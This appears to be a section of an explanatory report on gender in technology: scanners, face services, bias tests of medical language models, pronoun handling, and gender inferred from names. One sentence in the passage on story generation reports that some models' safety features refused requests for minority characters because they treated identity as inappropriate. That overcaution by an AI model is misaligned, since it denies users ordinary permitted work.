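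The agency changed the software instead of adding a third button. TSA (2022) announced the plan in March of that year, and Congress provided $18.6 million. Defense Daily's *Leidos To Upgrade Airport Body Scanners With AI Technology* reports that the upgrade covers more than 1,000 scanners. Until the upgrade, officers used less invasive checks when an alarm involved a sensitive area. According to TSA's *Transgender Passengers*, the new algorithm, which needs no male or female setting, came into use in June 2023 and cut false alarms by half. Defense Daily's *New Algorithm To Lower False Alarms In Body Scanners Is Effective* reports that an official gave Congress the same figure and said detection had also improved.

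That is a rare case in which removing the gender field seems to have made a system better at its main job. But the published figure for false alarms covers all passengers, and it could have been the same even if transgender passengers had not benefited. Suppose the old scanners gave false alarms for 10 percent of cisgender passengers and 50 percent of transgender passengers, who made up 1 in 200. If the new software halved the first rate and left the second unchanged, the overall rate would fall from 10.2 to 5.2 percent, a cut of 49 percent. Finding out whether transgender passengers benefited would require counting their alarms separately, but TSA has good reasons not to ask travellers whether they are transgender. Tests with volunteers could answer the question.

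Pat-downs still depend on gender. TSA's guidance was that an officer of the gender the passenger appeared to be, or of the gender the passenger requested, should do them. WSB-TV's *Lawsuit challenges TSA's ban on transgender officers conducting pat-downs* reports that the agency barred transgender officers from doing pat-downs in February 2025 to comply with President Trump's executive order on sex. An officer at Dulles airport, near Washington, sued, so by 2026 the legal dispute over gender at the checkpoint concerned the staff rather than the scanner.

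According to the *Mittereder v. Mullin et al Amended Complaint* (2026), Mittereder's job application asked "Were you born a male after 1959?", to check whether the military draft applied to her, and separately asked whether she was male or female. She answered "Yes" and "Female". On her first day at work, two managers met with her to discuss the application. When one asked about the mismatch, she told them she was transgender. Together, the questions worked like the two-step question that survey researchers recommend for identifying transgender people, although nobody had designed them for that purpose and they lacked the privacy of a survey.

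### What vendors and lawmakers changed

Google's service had no gender classifier in 2019, but its image-labelling feature, which lists the things in a picture, used gendered words. It labelled a trans man with long hair, eyeliner and red lipstick "lady". In February 2020 Google replaced the labels "man" and "woman" with "person", saying that gender cannot be inferred from appearance. IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial analysis software in June 2020, mainly because of concerns about surveillance and racial profiling. In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire the features of its face service that inferred gender, age and emotion.

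Amazon kept its male/female label. Its documentation warned developers that the label reflects how a face looks in one picture, and that they should not use it to determine a person's gender identity. The warning is accurate, but the people an app classifies never see it.

Scheuerman and colleagues had instead proposed replacing gender with labels for visible things such as a beard or make-up. They pointed out that a cosmetics company would rather reach everyone who wears make-up than everyone software classifies as a woman. The drawback is that developers would have to handle a long, changing list of labels instead of two values. Microsoft went further and also retired its labels for facial hair and make-up.

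The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates "biometric categorisation", its term for sorting people into categories by their bodily or behavioural data, and gives sex as one example of a category. Since February 2025 it has prohibited systems that use such data to deduce an individual's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The list does not include sex or gender identity, so the ban does not cover a shop camera that guesses whether each customer is a man or a woman, though data protection law may. The Act also requires organisations that use biometric categorisation to inform the people exposed to it. It is less clear whether gender classifiers count as "high-risk" systems, which carry heavier duties. The Act's annex refers to "sensitive or protected" attributes, which would seem to include sex, but its preamble ties the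 category to a list in data protection law that omits sex.

### Models that answer in words

Developers no longer need a special service to get gender labels, because they can use vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in ordinary words. Nothing in the design of these models limits them to two answers, but the person who writes the question usually does. When Girrbach and colleagues used three such models to label people in LAION-400M, they did not offer "nonbinary" as an answer, so its share was necessarily zero, as it was for the face services.

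Girrbach and colleagues also had a larger version of one of the three models write a caption for each person. Of the four captions they print as examples, two describe "a woman" and two just "a person", one of whom wears a white thobe, a robe that men wear in the Gulf states. Four examples can't establish a rate, but they show that this family of models can leave gender out when the question doesn't require it.

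Girrbach and colleagues studied a collection of captioned images and counted how often men and women appeared in those whose captions contained particular words. A simple linear formula using only those counts predicted 60 to 70 percent of the gender bias in models trained on the collection, both CLIP, which matches pictures with text, and Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures. This is evidence that the data cause much of the bias.

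Girrbach and colleagues report that current models agree almost perfectly with human ratings of perceived gender when there are two options. That would be a nearly perfect result by the standard of the 2018 audit, but it could still be poor by the standard of the 2019 audit, because the raters may be wrong about the gender of the person in the picture. Repeating the Instagram test on a current model would mean asking an open question and recording separately how often it answered with the person's own gender, another gender, or no gender. A high rate of "nonbinary" answers would not in itself be a success, since a model that based that answer on a haircut would be guessing just as the older software did.

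## Tests of language models when gender is not stated

A kidney equation gives no result for a patient whose sex is blank unless the software fills it in. A language model, a program trained on a huge amount of text to write replies, will answer a patient's message even if the message doesn't mention gender. To test whether mentioning gender changes the reply, researchers change only that part of the text and compare the replies.

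### One message in four versions

| Version | Message |
|---|---|
| Man | A 45-year-old man has had a cough for three weeks. He has no fever. Should he see a doctor? |
| Woman | A 45-year-old woman has had a cough for three weeks. She has no fever. Should she see a doctor? |
| Nonbinary person | A 45-year-old nonbinary person has had a cough for three weeks. They have no fever. Should they see a doctor? |
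| No gender | A 45-year-old patient has had a cough for three weeks. They have no fever. Should they see a doctor? |

If a model regularly sends the man to a doctor and tells the others to wait, the words for gender must be the cause, because nothing else changed. The last two versions look almost the same because "they" is both the usual pronoun for someone of unstated gender and the pronoun of many nonbinary people. But the third message states the patient's gender and the fourth doesn't, the same distinction HL7 makes with its codes for "other" and "unknown". A study that uses only the fourth can't show how a model treats nonbinary patients.

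The test also needs a baseline, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Developers control the randomness with a setting called temperature. Suppose a model changes its advice in 10 percent of cases when it gets the same message twice, and in 12 percent when the man in the message is changed to a woman. The gender change accounts for only about 2 points, but a researcher who never repeated the original message would attribute all 12 to gender.

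### Patients' messages with the gender swapped or removed

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, included that baseline. They used 61 questions from cancer patients, with medical summaries written by GPT-4, and 147 posts from a Reddit forum where doctors answer health questions, after removing cases that make sense for only one sex, such as prostate cancer. A small language model rewrote each message once with the gender swapped and once with it removed. Other versions kept the gender but had typing errors, extra spaces or more dramatic wording. GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and a medical model called Palmyra-Med each answered every version three times.

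The table shows how often models changed their advice about managing at home, and how often they wrongly switched to recommending home management when doctors thought the patient needed care. Both figures are in percentage points above the baseline.

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Wrongly switched to managing at home |
|---|---|---|
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.3 |
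| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| More dramatic wording | 12.9 | 5.9 |

Swapping the gender changed the advice about as often as typing errors did. Gender appears to matter more in the second column, but each figure has a margin of error of nearly 2 points, so most of the differences could be chance. Gourabathina and colleagues attribute the results to general brittleness and don't claim that any one change reliably pushes the advice in one direction. When they tested diagnosis on 1,333 exam-style cases, accuracy fell by 7 to 9 points after gender edits and by 6.5 to 7.5 points after typing errors.

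The researchers also found some evidence of unequal treatment. After they inserted extra spaces, the models made about 7 percent more errors for women than for men. They also asked each model to guess the patient's gender from the text without gender words, and found similar gaps between the patients it guessed were women and those it guessed were men. Deleting "she" from a message evidently leaves other cues to the patient's gender.

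One weakness of the design is that a language model did the gender rewriting. If it also tidied a sentence or dropped a detail, the effect of that change would look like an effect of gender. A good check would be to have the same model rewrite each message without changing the gender.

### Doctors given the same edits

A model's inconsistency matters more if doctors are more consistent. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten physicians with five models released in 2024 and 2025. Three physicians judged each scenario, and none saw two versions of the same case. The physicians' majority vote on each original case counted as the correct answer to three questions: whether the patient could manage at home, whether they should see a clinician, and whether they needed a test or referral.

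| | Accuracy on original cases (%) | Average fall after gender edits (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 90.5 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.3 | 89.7 | 2.2 |
| MedGemma | 74.2 | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 91.7 | 3.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 89.9 | 10.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (a smaller version) | 78.1 | 15.0 |

Overall, the paper concludes that models are more sensitive to gender edits than physicians are. This is clearly true of Qwen and DeepSeek, but Llama's accuracy fell by the same amount as the physicians'. The comparison probably makes Llama look better than it should, because each physician's own vote helped decide the correct answers to the original cases. This raised the physicians' starting score and made their drop look larger than it was.

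The errors did not consistently disadvantage women. When Gourabathina and colleagues separated cases by the original patient's gender, most differences in accuracy were not significant. The exception was MedGemma, which was less accurate for women on whether they should see a clinician.

Neither study includes a version in which the patient is identified as nonbinary. The 2025 paper uses the gender-removed messages to represent nonbinary patients and others who use neutral pronouns, but the word "nonbinary" never appears in them, so the test would not detect a model that gave worse advice when a message included that word. The 2026 study also excluded every case that mentioned testosterone, estrogen or hormone therapy, because swapping the patient's gender could make the case medically impossible. This exclusion is sensible, but it also removes most messages in which transgender patients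 mention their treatment.

### Emergency cases with a label attached

Other researchers keep the case the same and add a label. Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024), in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 500 emergency department cases without demographic details. They then made 23 labeled copies of each, with labels for gender identity, race, income, housing or sexual orientation. For every version, nine other models answered how urgent the case was, what tests the patient needed, where to treat them and whether they needed a mental health assessment, which produced 432,000 answers.

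The labels had the largest effect on the mental health question. GPT-4o recommended an assessment 40.6 percent more often for transgender men than for unlabelled patients. Across all nine models, transgender men and women scored only 0.015 to 0.018 higher on urgency, on a scale from 0 to 1. With so many answers, even a difference too small to affect care can be statistically significant, as this one was. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), the final version of the study doubled the number of cases, used 32 backgrounds, and again found that some models recommended more mental health evaluations because of the patient's background.

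Several teams have repeated the test on newer systems. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, gave 500 cases to GPT-5, which recommended mental health screening for every case with certain LGBTQIA+ labels. GPT-4o had recommended it for 41 to 73 percent of cases in comparable groups. *Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* applied the same questions to OpenEvidence, a system that bases its answers on medical literature and that tens of thousands of American doctors use daily. OpenEvidence recommended screening for 9 percent of unlabelled cases, 22 to 24 percent of cases labelled transgender, and 47 percent of those labelled "Black transgender woman". Its answers on urgency, tests and treatment stayed consistent across labels.

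Transgender people have higher rates of depression than the general population, and a screening costs little, so it is defensible for a model to screen them more often. But the cases were clinically identical, and a rate of 100 percent means that the label alone determined the model's answer, whatever had brought the patient to hospital. Extra screening can also do harm if a doctor starts to look for a psychological explanation of a physical complaint.

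The direction of the effect isn't stable either. In *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 100 cases of dizziness, collecting about two million answers. The models referred Black transgender women for mental health care 12.2 percentage points less often than unlabelled patients. The gaps between groups shrank when the case contained clearer diagnostic information.

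Labels have had less effect on tasks with written rules. In *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model Clinical Trial Screening*, models judged whether patients were eligible for clinical trials, and the label "transgender woman" changed the average judgement by 0.008, which was indistinguishable from zero. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 cases with eight combinations of race and sex. Basic prompts produced ten significant differences between groups in diagnostic accuracy, while prompts with instructions to reason step by step produced none.

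Gender also had no significant effect in a test of ChatGPT Health, a service for the public that OpenAI launched in January 2026, according to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026). The service did underestimate the urgency of 52 percent of true emergencies. University of Nebraska Medical Center's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports that the researchers collected 960 responses to 60 cases. If half the responses were about women, the margin of error would be roughly 6 points, so the test rules out a large gender gap but not a small one.

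### What the models fill in

Some tests require a model to choose a gender. For *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning by Large Language Models* (2026), Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues wrote 50 cases in which the patient's sex should not affect the first steps of diagnosis, removed every reference to sex, and told four models to answer "male" or "female". They then repeated the test with the option to abstain.

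| Model | Answered "female" when forced to choose (%) | Abstained when allowed to (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 70 | 100 |
| DeepSeek | 61 | 58 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 | 84 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36 | 80 |

The models' answers varied strongly by medical specialty, which these averages don't show. All four labelled every psychiatry, rheumatology and haematology case female and every cardiology and urology case male. GPT-4o mini's answers were the most lopsided of the four when it had to choose female or male, but it abstained every time it was allowed to, so much of the skew in the first column comes from offering only two options. The models still differed greatly in how often they abstained when they could.

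Tsintsiper and colleagues also asked for the five most likely diagnoses for a male and a female version of each case. At the middle temperature setting, the two lists differed by at least one diagnosis in 58 to 78 percent of cases. The average overlap score was between 0.66 and 0.78. Two lists of five that share four items score 0.67 (four shared diagnoses out of six different ones), so the lists typically differed by about one diagnosis. Some of this difference would also appear between two lists for the same man, since the overlap fell as the temperature rose. The study compared only men with women, so it can't separate the effect of sex from random variation.

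When a prompt asks for a story or an example patient without stating a gender, the model is free to choose one. Brigham and Women's Hospital reports that when researchers asked GPT-4 to describe a patient with the lung disease sarcoidosis, it described a Black woman 81 percent of the time. Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated this in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* with two newer models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The models wrote descriptions of 36,000 patients with 18 diseases, and the researchers compared the share of women with American statistics. The share was off by more than 20 percentage points for 10 of the 18 diseases with o3-mini and 12 with DeepSeek-R1. Both models exaggerated the share of whichever gender was in the majority.

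This can happen even when a model has learned the right statistics. If 65 percent of people with a disease are women, a model that always writes about the most likely patient will produce only women, overstating their share by 35 percentage points. In a sample of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, Docking and colleagues found phrases such as "more prevalent in" but no percentages. Choosing the typical patient may be reasonable for one textbook example, but it causes harm when a medical school or a developer generates thousands of examples and treats them as a population.

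Docking and colleagues counted only men and women. In *We Don't Talk About That* (2024), Devinney, Björklund and Björklund found that stories written by language models in Swedish and English usually defaulted to dominant identities. The safety features of some models also treated discussion of identity as inappropriate, so the models could refuse requests for a character from a minority.

Translation can require a model to choose a gender that the source text does not state. In the Turkish sentence "o bir doktor" ("he or she is a doctor"), "o" can mean he, she or it, but an English translation normally has to pick one. Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2019) translated sentences of this kind from twelve languages with Google Translate and found that it chose "he" more often than the share of men in those jobs would justify. Translating neutrally from English into a language that marks gender on nouns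 is harder still, because it may require rewording the whole sentence. In *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (2025), Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues tested language models on translation from English into Spanish, German, Italian and Greek. The models could identify when a neutral translation was appropriate but did not consistently write one.

### Whose pronoun is it?

In "The lawyer phoned the secretary because she was running late", "she" could be either person. In 2018, two sets of test sentences showed that coreference software, which has to pick one of them, relied on job stereotypes. Rudinger and colleagues used Winogender to show that systems' choices followed the share of women in each occupation, and Zhao and colleagues used WinoBias to show that systems were more accurate when the pronoun fitted the stereotype. Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023) found a similar bias in four language models,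 which were three to six times as likely to choose the job that matched the stereotype for the pronoun's gender. In 95 percent of the test items, the models did not account for the ambiguity.

Models can also make a different error, using the wrong pronouns for a person whose pronouns the text states. A test might begin "Robin uses the pronouns xe and xem" and ask the model to complete "Robin left early because ___ had a train to catch". "Xe" is a neopronoun, a newer pronoun that some people use instead of he, she or they. *MISGENDERED* (Hossain, Dev and Singh, 2023) tested the language models of the time on thousands of such sentences. The models got singular "they" right 34.2 percent of the time and neopronouns 7.7 percent. Tang and colleagues updated the test in 2025 with models including GPT-4o and Claude 4, and found clear improvement on "they" but inconsistent results on neopronouns.

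Part of the explanation is how models read text. Before training, a program called a tokenizer builds a vocabulary of common words and word fragments by repeatedly merging the character sequences that occur together most often. "She" and "her" are frequent enough to have their own entries. A rare word such as "xem" may not have one, so the tokenizer splits it into pieces that also occur in many unrelated words. Ovalle and colleagues showed in *Tokenization Matters* (2024) that this splitting contributes to misgendering, because the model has trouble learning that the pieces together behave like a pronoun. They also tried changing the tokenizer, one of several remedies researchers have tested.

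Fragments can't explain the errors with "they", which is one of the most common words in English. A more likely cause is that "he" or "she" followed a single named person far more often than "they" did in the training data, and the instruction at the start of the prompt did not outweigh that pattern. This would also fit the improvement in newer models, which are generally better at following instructions.

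### When a group has been left out

Critics often say that a system "erases" nonbinary people. A possible example is clinic software that summarises a patient's message, "I'm nonbinary, I'm 45, and I've had a cough for three weeks", as "Woman, 45, three-week cough". In *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) define erasure through six components. They found that most papers on natural language processing (NLP) that use the word leave out something needed to test the claim.

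| Component | In this example |
|---|---|
| Target: who or what is missing | The patient's nonbinary identity |
| Object of analysis: where it is missing | The summary |
| Base knowledge: the information the output should reflect | The patient's message |
| Background conditions: the harmful pattern that the omission continues | Records that count nonbinary people as men or women |
| Alternative: an output that continues the pattern less | "Nonbinary patient, 45, three-week cough" |
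| De-emphasis: how the output plays down the target compared with the alternative | It replaces the identity with "woman" |

If the message had not mentioned gender, the word "woman" would be an unfounded guess, but the summary would not have left out anything the patient wrote. If the summary had kept "nonbinary" and added a needless mental health referral, it would still state the patient's identity, and the harm would be unequal treatment. The emergency department studies therefore give evidence of unequal treatment, while a wrong pronoun after a clear instruction comes closer to evidence of erasure. Unequal treatment and erasure can overlap, since Liu and colleagues count incorrect information as one way to hide a fact, such as when the press called the diver Tom Daley gay although his own statements suggested that he was bisexual.

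Stories are harder to judge because there is no source text to compare them with. One could count transgender characters, but 100 stories without one would prove little. If a model made 1 character in 200 transgender, roughly the share among adults, 61 percent of such batches would still contain none. Chance would become an unlikely explanation only after about 600 stories without one. Even then, a character whose gender history never comes up could be transgender. Liu and colleagues also question whether population shares are the right standard. They criticize a study for comparing how often a model named each country with the number of English speakers living there without explaining why the two should match.

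For the article *Revealed* (Parsons, 2026), the British outlet QueerAF put 168 questions about trans people to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Of the 504 answers, 94 percent contained at least one legal or medical term. Parsons argues that the chatbots present trans life as a legal and medical matter, even when the question is about something else.

Trans people are the subject of those answers, so a claim of erasure would have to be about something else, such as the absence of trans people's own accounts of their lives. The 94 percent figure doesn't measure whether the answers drew on those accounts. An answer counted if it contained a single medical or legal term, and some of the questions were about healthcare or policy, where a good answer needs such terms. A stronger test would count only the questions on other subjects, record whether each answer used any trans person's account, and ask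 the same chatbots matching questions about another group.

### From an edited prompt to a real patient

Tests with edited prompts are quick to run. For the 2026 comparison with physicians, Gourabathina and colleagues ran four of their five models on more than 6,000 scenarios in under a week. Researchers can also present the same patient as a man, a woman and a person of no stated gender, which is impossible in a hospital study. If a hospital study found that women were treated differently, researchers would have to consider whether the women were ill in different ways.

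Real patients rarely introduce themselves by stating their gender. They mention a wife or a prescription, use a name, or have told the chatbot their gender in an earlier conversation. A transgender man may leave out that he is transgender because he expects worse treatment, or mention it because it is relevant to his symptoms. The researchers' prompts also leave nothing out, while a real user may forget the most important symptom. Finally, a recommendation affects care only if the patient or a doctor follows it.

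Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, says the decisive test for systems that patients use is how they perform in real triage, where human clinicians currently do better. In one of the studies he discusses, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems and asked them to identify the condition, some with the help of a language model. The models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent, no better than people without a model.

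A trial like that could compare how well chatbots serve people of different genders. It would have to recruit transgender and nonbinary people deliberately, because researchers need about 390 people in each group to reliably detect a fall in success from 50 to 40 percent.

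## Inferring gender in order to measure bias

Measuring whether researchers cite women less than men requires knowing which authors are women, but publication databases mostly list names, titles and dates. American lenders face the same difficulty because the law limits what they may collect. Dong and Wang note that the US tax service and patent office face it too.

Researchers often infer missing gender data from first names. *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition* (Lockhart, King and Munsch, 2023) explains that most tools look a name up in a reference list, such as American baby-name records. If 77 percent of the Leslies on the list are women, the tool gives any new Leslie a 77 percent chance of being a woman. Many users then record every Leslie as female, which is wrong for 23 in 100.

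The right percentage also depends on the share of women in the data. In the American Sociological Association, women make up 83 percent of the section on sex and gender and 33 percent of the section on mathematical sociology. If the 77 percent came from a list that was half women, a Leslie in the first section has about a 94 percent chance of being a woman, and a Leslie in the second has about a 62 percent chance.

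### The case against predicting gender

Keyes's objection would apply even if the software made no mistakes. Transgender people know their gender even though society assumed a different one, so a system that assigns gender from the outside overrides the only person who can know it. Adding transgender people to the training data does not change this. Keyes calls a trans-inclusive version "a contradiction in terms" and therefore recommends that people stop building these systems.

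Inferring gender has practical harms as well. Researchers have proposed billboards that show cars to men and dresses to women, and a trans man who saw one switch to dresses as he approached would know it had classified him as a woman. Keyes cites studies that link misgendering to lower self-esteem and a stronger sense of stigma. Software can also make gender norms harder to change. People revise their ideas about what a woman looks like as they meet more women, but a classifier's criteria stay the same until a developer updates it. Dong and Wang describe transgender people who use such software to test whether strangers will see them as they wish, and who then have to meet its criteria to get the answer they want.

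Most of these objections concern software that acts on individuals, such as by choosing which advertisements they see or barring them from a toilet. An auditor who infers the gender of 40,000 cited authors and publishes one percentage does neither, but the complaint about authority still applies. Some people publish under initials or choose an androgynous name precisely so that readers can't sort them by gender, and the auditor sorts them anyway. Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, consider it unacceptable to infer real people's gender from their names. Three of the researchers are trans and have names that the popular tools probably can't interpret.

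### Illegitimate but possibly valid

Dong and Wang accept the objection but argue that it settles less than its supporters think. They call a gender prediction illegitimate if it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender, and they conclude that every gender prediction does so to some degree. Whether a measurement is valid, meaning that it captures what it is meant to capture, is a separate question. An oppressive state might identify members of a minority with perfect accuracy and still have no right to do it. Similarly, gender labels that have no authority over anyone might still produce a correct total. In their usage, an illegitimate prediction can still be permissible if its purpose justifies the restriction and the restriction goes no further than the purpose requires.

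The second half of their argument is about what an audit for sexism measures, and for this they borrow a distinction from the writer Julia Serano. Traditional sexism favours men and masculinity over women and femininity. Oppositional sexism targets people who depart from gender norms, and includes hostility to transgender and gay people.

Traditional sexism often depends on perceived gender. A man who harasses women in the street will also harass a nonbinary person he takes for a woman, and a recruiter who reads a CV may have only a name to go on. An auditor of that recruiter needs to know which gender the recruiter would infer from the name, so a label can be correct for the audit even if it misstates the applicant's gender. Dong and Wang illustrate this with four studies of employment.

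| Source of the gender label | Valid for measuring | Not valid for measuring |
|---|---|---|
| What people say their gender is | Differences in pay | Discrimination by online recruiters |
| Perceived gender, inferred from online photos | Discrimination by online recruiters | Differences in pay |

Oppositional sexism is different because it often arises from a mismatch between someone's identity and what others expect, and imputation records only the expectation. If it labels a trans man female, it counts him as a woman, and it has no label for a nonbinary person. Dong and Wang acknowledge that software might recognise people who look unconventional for their gender, who face some of this sexism whether or not they are transgender.

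The "not valid" entry for inferred gender and pay seems too strict. If gender inferred from photos were correct for 97 people in 100, and the errors were random, it would give a decent estimate of the pay gap. The paper also separates two kinds of sexism more sharply than trans women experience them, since they often meet both at once, as Serano stresses.

Dong and Wang add a political reason not to dismiss all imputation as invalid. In 2013 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau estimated borrowers' race from their surnames and addresses and used the estimates to find racial disparities in car loans. Companies and politicians who wanted to curb the agency attacked the method as bad statistics. Treating all inferred labels as worthless would have helped them, though this does not show that any particular set of labels is good.

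### Generated images, films and names

The argument for inferring gender is strongest for image generators. Auditors ask a generator for pictures of doctors or nurses and count how many look like men. The people pictured aren't real, so they can't be misgendered, and perceived gender is the only gender they have. The audit still reinforces the idea that gender is visible. Some auditors reduce this effect by sorting pictures by how similar they are to groups of reference images, without assigning a gender to each picture. Dong and Wang doubt that anyone can interpret the result without predicting gender at some point.

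Film is harder because actors are real people. Researchers have measured men's and women's screen time by running a face classifier on individual frames. Audiences also hear a character's voice and notice whether others say "sir" or "madam", so a still face is a poor substitute for what they perceive. One study used the label "androgynous" both for frames with people of several genders and for frames where the model was unsure. Dong and Wang think it would be more valid to identify the actors and look up their biographies or the descriptions of their characters. Doing that automatically requires facial recognition, which raises its own ethical problems.

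Names are the case where they find nothing that makes inferring gender less illegitimate. They discuss four objections to validity from Gautam and colleagues: names don't correspond exactly to genders, researchers mix up different aspects of gender, a tool tested on one population may fail on another, and the choice of categories shapes the findings. They answer the first by using probabilities. For the next two, they would define the target narrowly, as "perceived gender based on written name", and have suitable people, such as recruiters, label the names. They regard the last as a problem for every study of discrimination.

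This works for a study of recruiters but less well for a count of how many women publish in a field, because the count depends on who the authors are. Experimenters who invent job applicants and send out the same CV under a man's and a woman's name avoid much of the difficulty, since no real applicant gets a wrong label.

Dong and Wang accept inferring real people's gender only when there is no reasonable alternative, and they set other conditions too. The audit must bring a real benefit, so an accurate audit of something trivial doesn't qualify. The label should describe one aspect of gender in one setting. The inputs should preferably be things people have some control over, such as clothes or hairstyle, rather than the shape of the face. The auditor should report results only for groups.

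### What random errors do to a gap

Suppose a bank approves 60 percent of men's loan applications and 50 percent of women's, with equal numbers of each, and software gives 10 percent of each group the wrong gender label at random. The people labelled female are then 90 percent women and 10 percent men, and their approval rate is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 60 = 51 percent. For those labelled male it is 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 50 = 59 percent. The measured gap is therefore 8 points, although the true gap is 10.

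In general, if *M* and *W* are the true rates for men and women and *e* is the error rate in each group, the observed gap is

[(1 − *e*)*M* + *eW*] − [(1 − *e*)*W* + *eM*] = (1 − 2*e*)(*M* − *W*).

As long as *e* is below one half, random errors shrink a gap but can't create or reverse one. An auditor who knows *e* can correct for this, here by dividing the measured gap of 8 by 0.8.

The measured gap shrinks more when the groups are unequal in size. If only 200 of 1,000 applicants are women, then with the same 10 percent error rate, the group labeled "female" contains 180 women and 80 men, and the group labeled "male" contains 720 men and 20 women. The 10-point gap then appears to be about 6.7 points. An audit of a mostly male field therefore needs more accurate labels than an audit of a balanced one.

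Dong and Wang recommend using the probabilities themselves because rounding them discards information. If a bank approves 51 percent of customers whose names have a 90 percent chance of belonging to a woman, and 59 percent of those whose names have a 10 percent chance, then an 80-point difference in probability corresponds to an 8-point difference in approval, so the full gap between women and men is 10 points. This holds if the probabilities are right for the bank's customers and names are related to approval only through gender.

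The second assumption fails when loan officers discriminate by the gender they infer from a name. If they treat every Leslie as a woman, labelling a male Leslie female is not an error for the purpose of the audit, and correcting for it would exaggerate the gap.

### Errors concentrated in some groups

Lockhart and colleagues checked whether errors in inferring gender from names are random. They emailed people who had published in sociology, economics and communication journals and asked about their gender, ethnicity and other traits. About 14 percent replied, or 19,924 people. They then ran the published names through four tools. The most popular, genderize.io, was wrong for 4.6 percent of the people it labelled. It mislabelled women 3.5 times as often as men, which works out to roughly 6.5 percent of women and 2 percent of men.

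Ethnicity made a bigger difference. The tool mislabelled 43 percent of Chinese women and 13 percent of Chinese men, partly because the databases keep names only in Latin letters. "Zhang Wei" can be a typically male name or a typically female one, depending on the Chinese characters used to write it.

With those error rates and equal numbers of men and women, a true gap of 10 points between Chinese men and Chinese women would appear as 4.8 points. The same gap among people with easily classified names would still appear close to 10. An auditor who compared the two might conclude that Chinese women face about half as much sexism as the other women, when the difference came from the software's errors.

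Errors concentrated in one group of names can also create a gap where none exists. Suppose a journal treats men and women identically but accepts 30 percent of papers by authors with European names and 20 percent by authors with Chinese names. Of 1,000 women and 1,000 men, 200 each have Chinese names. If the software classifies every European name correctly and makes the errors above on the Chinese ones, it moves 86 women into the male group and 26 men into the female group. The acceptance rate is then 28.5 percent for "women" and 27.5 percent for "men". The journal seems to favour women slightly, and the same errors would hide a real disadvantage of one point.

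A newer test had a better mix of nationalities. In *Performance of name-to-gender inference*, Sebo, Shamsi and Wang (2026) tested tools on 11,999 marathon finishers, using the names, nationalities and self-reported gender that marathons publish. The best tool, NamSor, mislabelled 4.8 percent of runners overall, with error rates of 0.4 percent for Europeans, 12.8 percent for Asians and 23 percent for Chinese runners. NamSor's errors fell about equally on men and women. Another tool, Gender API, labelled 12 percent of women as men and 5 percent of men as women, so two auditors could find different gender gaps in the same data by using different tools.

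Users often respond by keeping only the confident guesses. When Sebo and colleagues kept only NamSor's guesses of 90 percent confidence or more, errors among the remaining names fell to 1.1 percent, but about a fifth of the runners no longer had a label. Given the regional figures, many of those runners were probably Asian. Analysts using data from Washington's transit agency considered the same step for *Inferring Mobility of Care Travel Behavior From Transit Origin-Destination Data* (2022), but decided against it because it would have disproportionately excluded women and riders of colour.

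Lockhart and colleagues report an error rate of 57 percent for transgender respondents. Nearly all the errors were for people who are also nonbinary, whom the tool, like the face services, always mislabels. The paper's figures imply that it mislabelled only about 4 of the roughly 46 transgender men and women, perhaps because many had taken names that fit their gender. That is far better than the face services did on trans men, though 46 people are too few for a firm estimate. If journals rejected nonbinary authors' papers twice as often, the rejections would be split between the male and female totals, and because only 150 of some 18,000 respondents were nonbinary, neither total would change noticeably.

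### When the measurement steers the remedy

Inferred labels also affect what people do about bias. Some scientific papers now include a citation diversity statement, which gives a software estimate of the gender mix of the people they cite. *The Legibility Gap* (Wang, Cervantez and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 papers that had such statements with 432 similar papers that did not. Recognisably female names made up 30.8 percent of cited authors in the papers with statements and 23.8 percent in those without. The share of male names was about the same. The difference came from names whose gender the software couldn't tell, whose share was 8.6 percentage points lower in the papers with statements. Authors with Chinese, Japanese and Arab names were among those cited less.

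The comparison can't show how many of the missing authors were women, because Wang and colleagues had to infer gender from names too. It also can't show that the statements caused the change, so the researchers ran an experiment in which 750 Americans picked scholars for an advertising campaign. Before the final pick, half the participants learned what percentage of their choices so far were women. This raised the share who picked a Western woman from 10.8 to 21.1 percent. The share who picked an Eastern woman rose from 8.2 to 10.8 percent, but that increase could be due to chance.

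A second experiment, with 1,443 people in China, South Korea, Italy and Germany, found the same pattern. Even among the Chinese and Korean participants, the feedback raised the selection of Eastern women only from 8.1 to 9.0 percent. Familiarity with a culture evidently did not help much when the names were in Latin letters.

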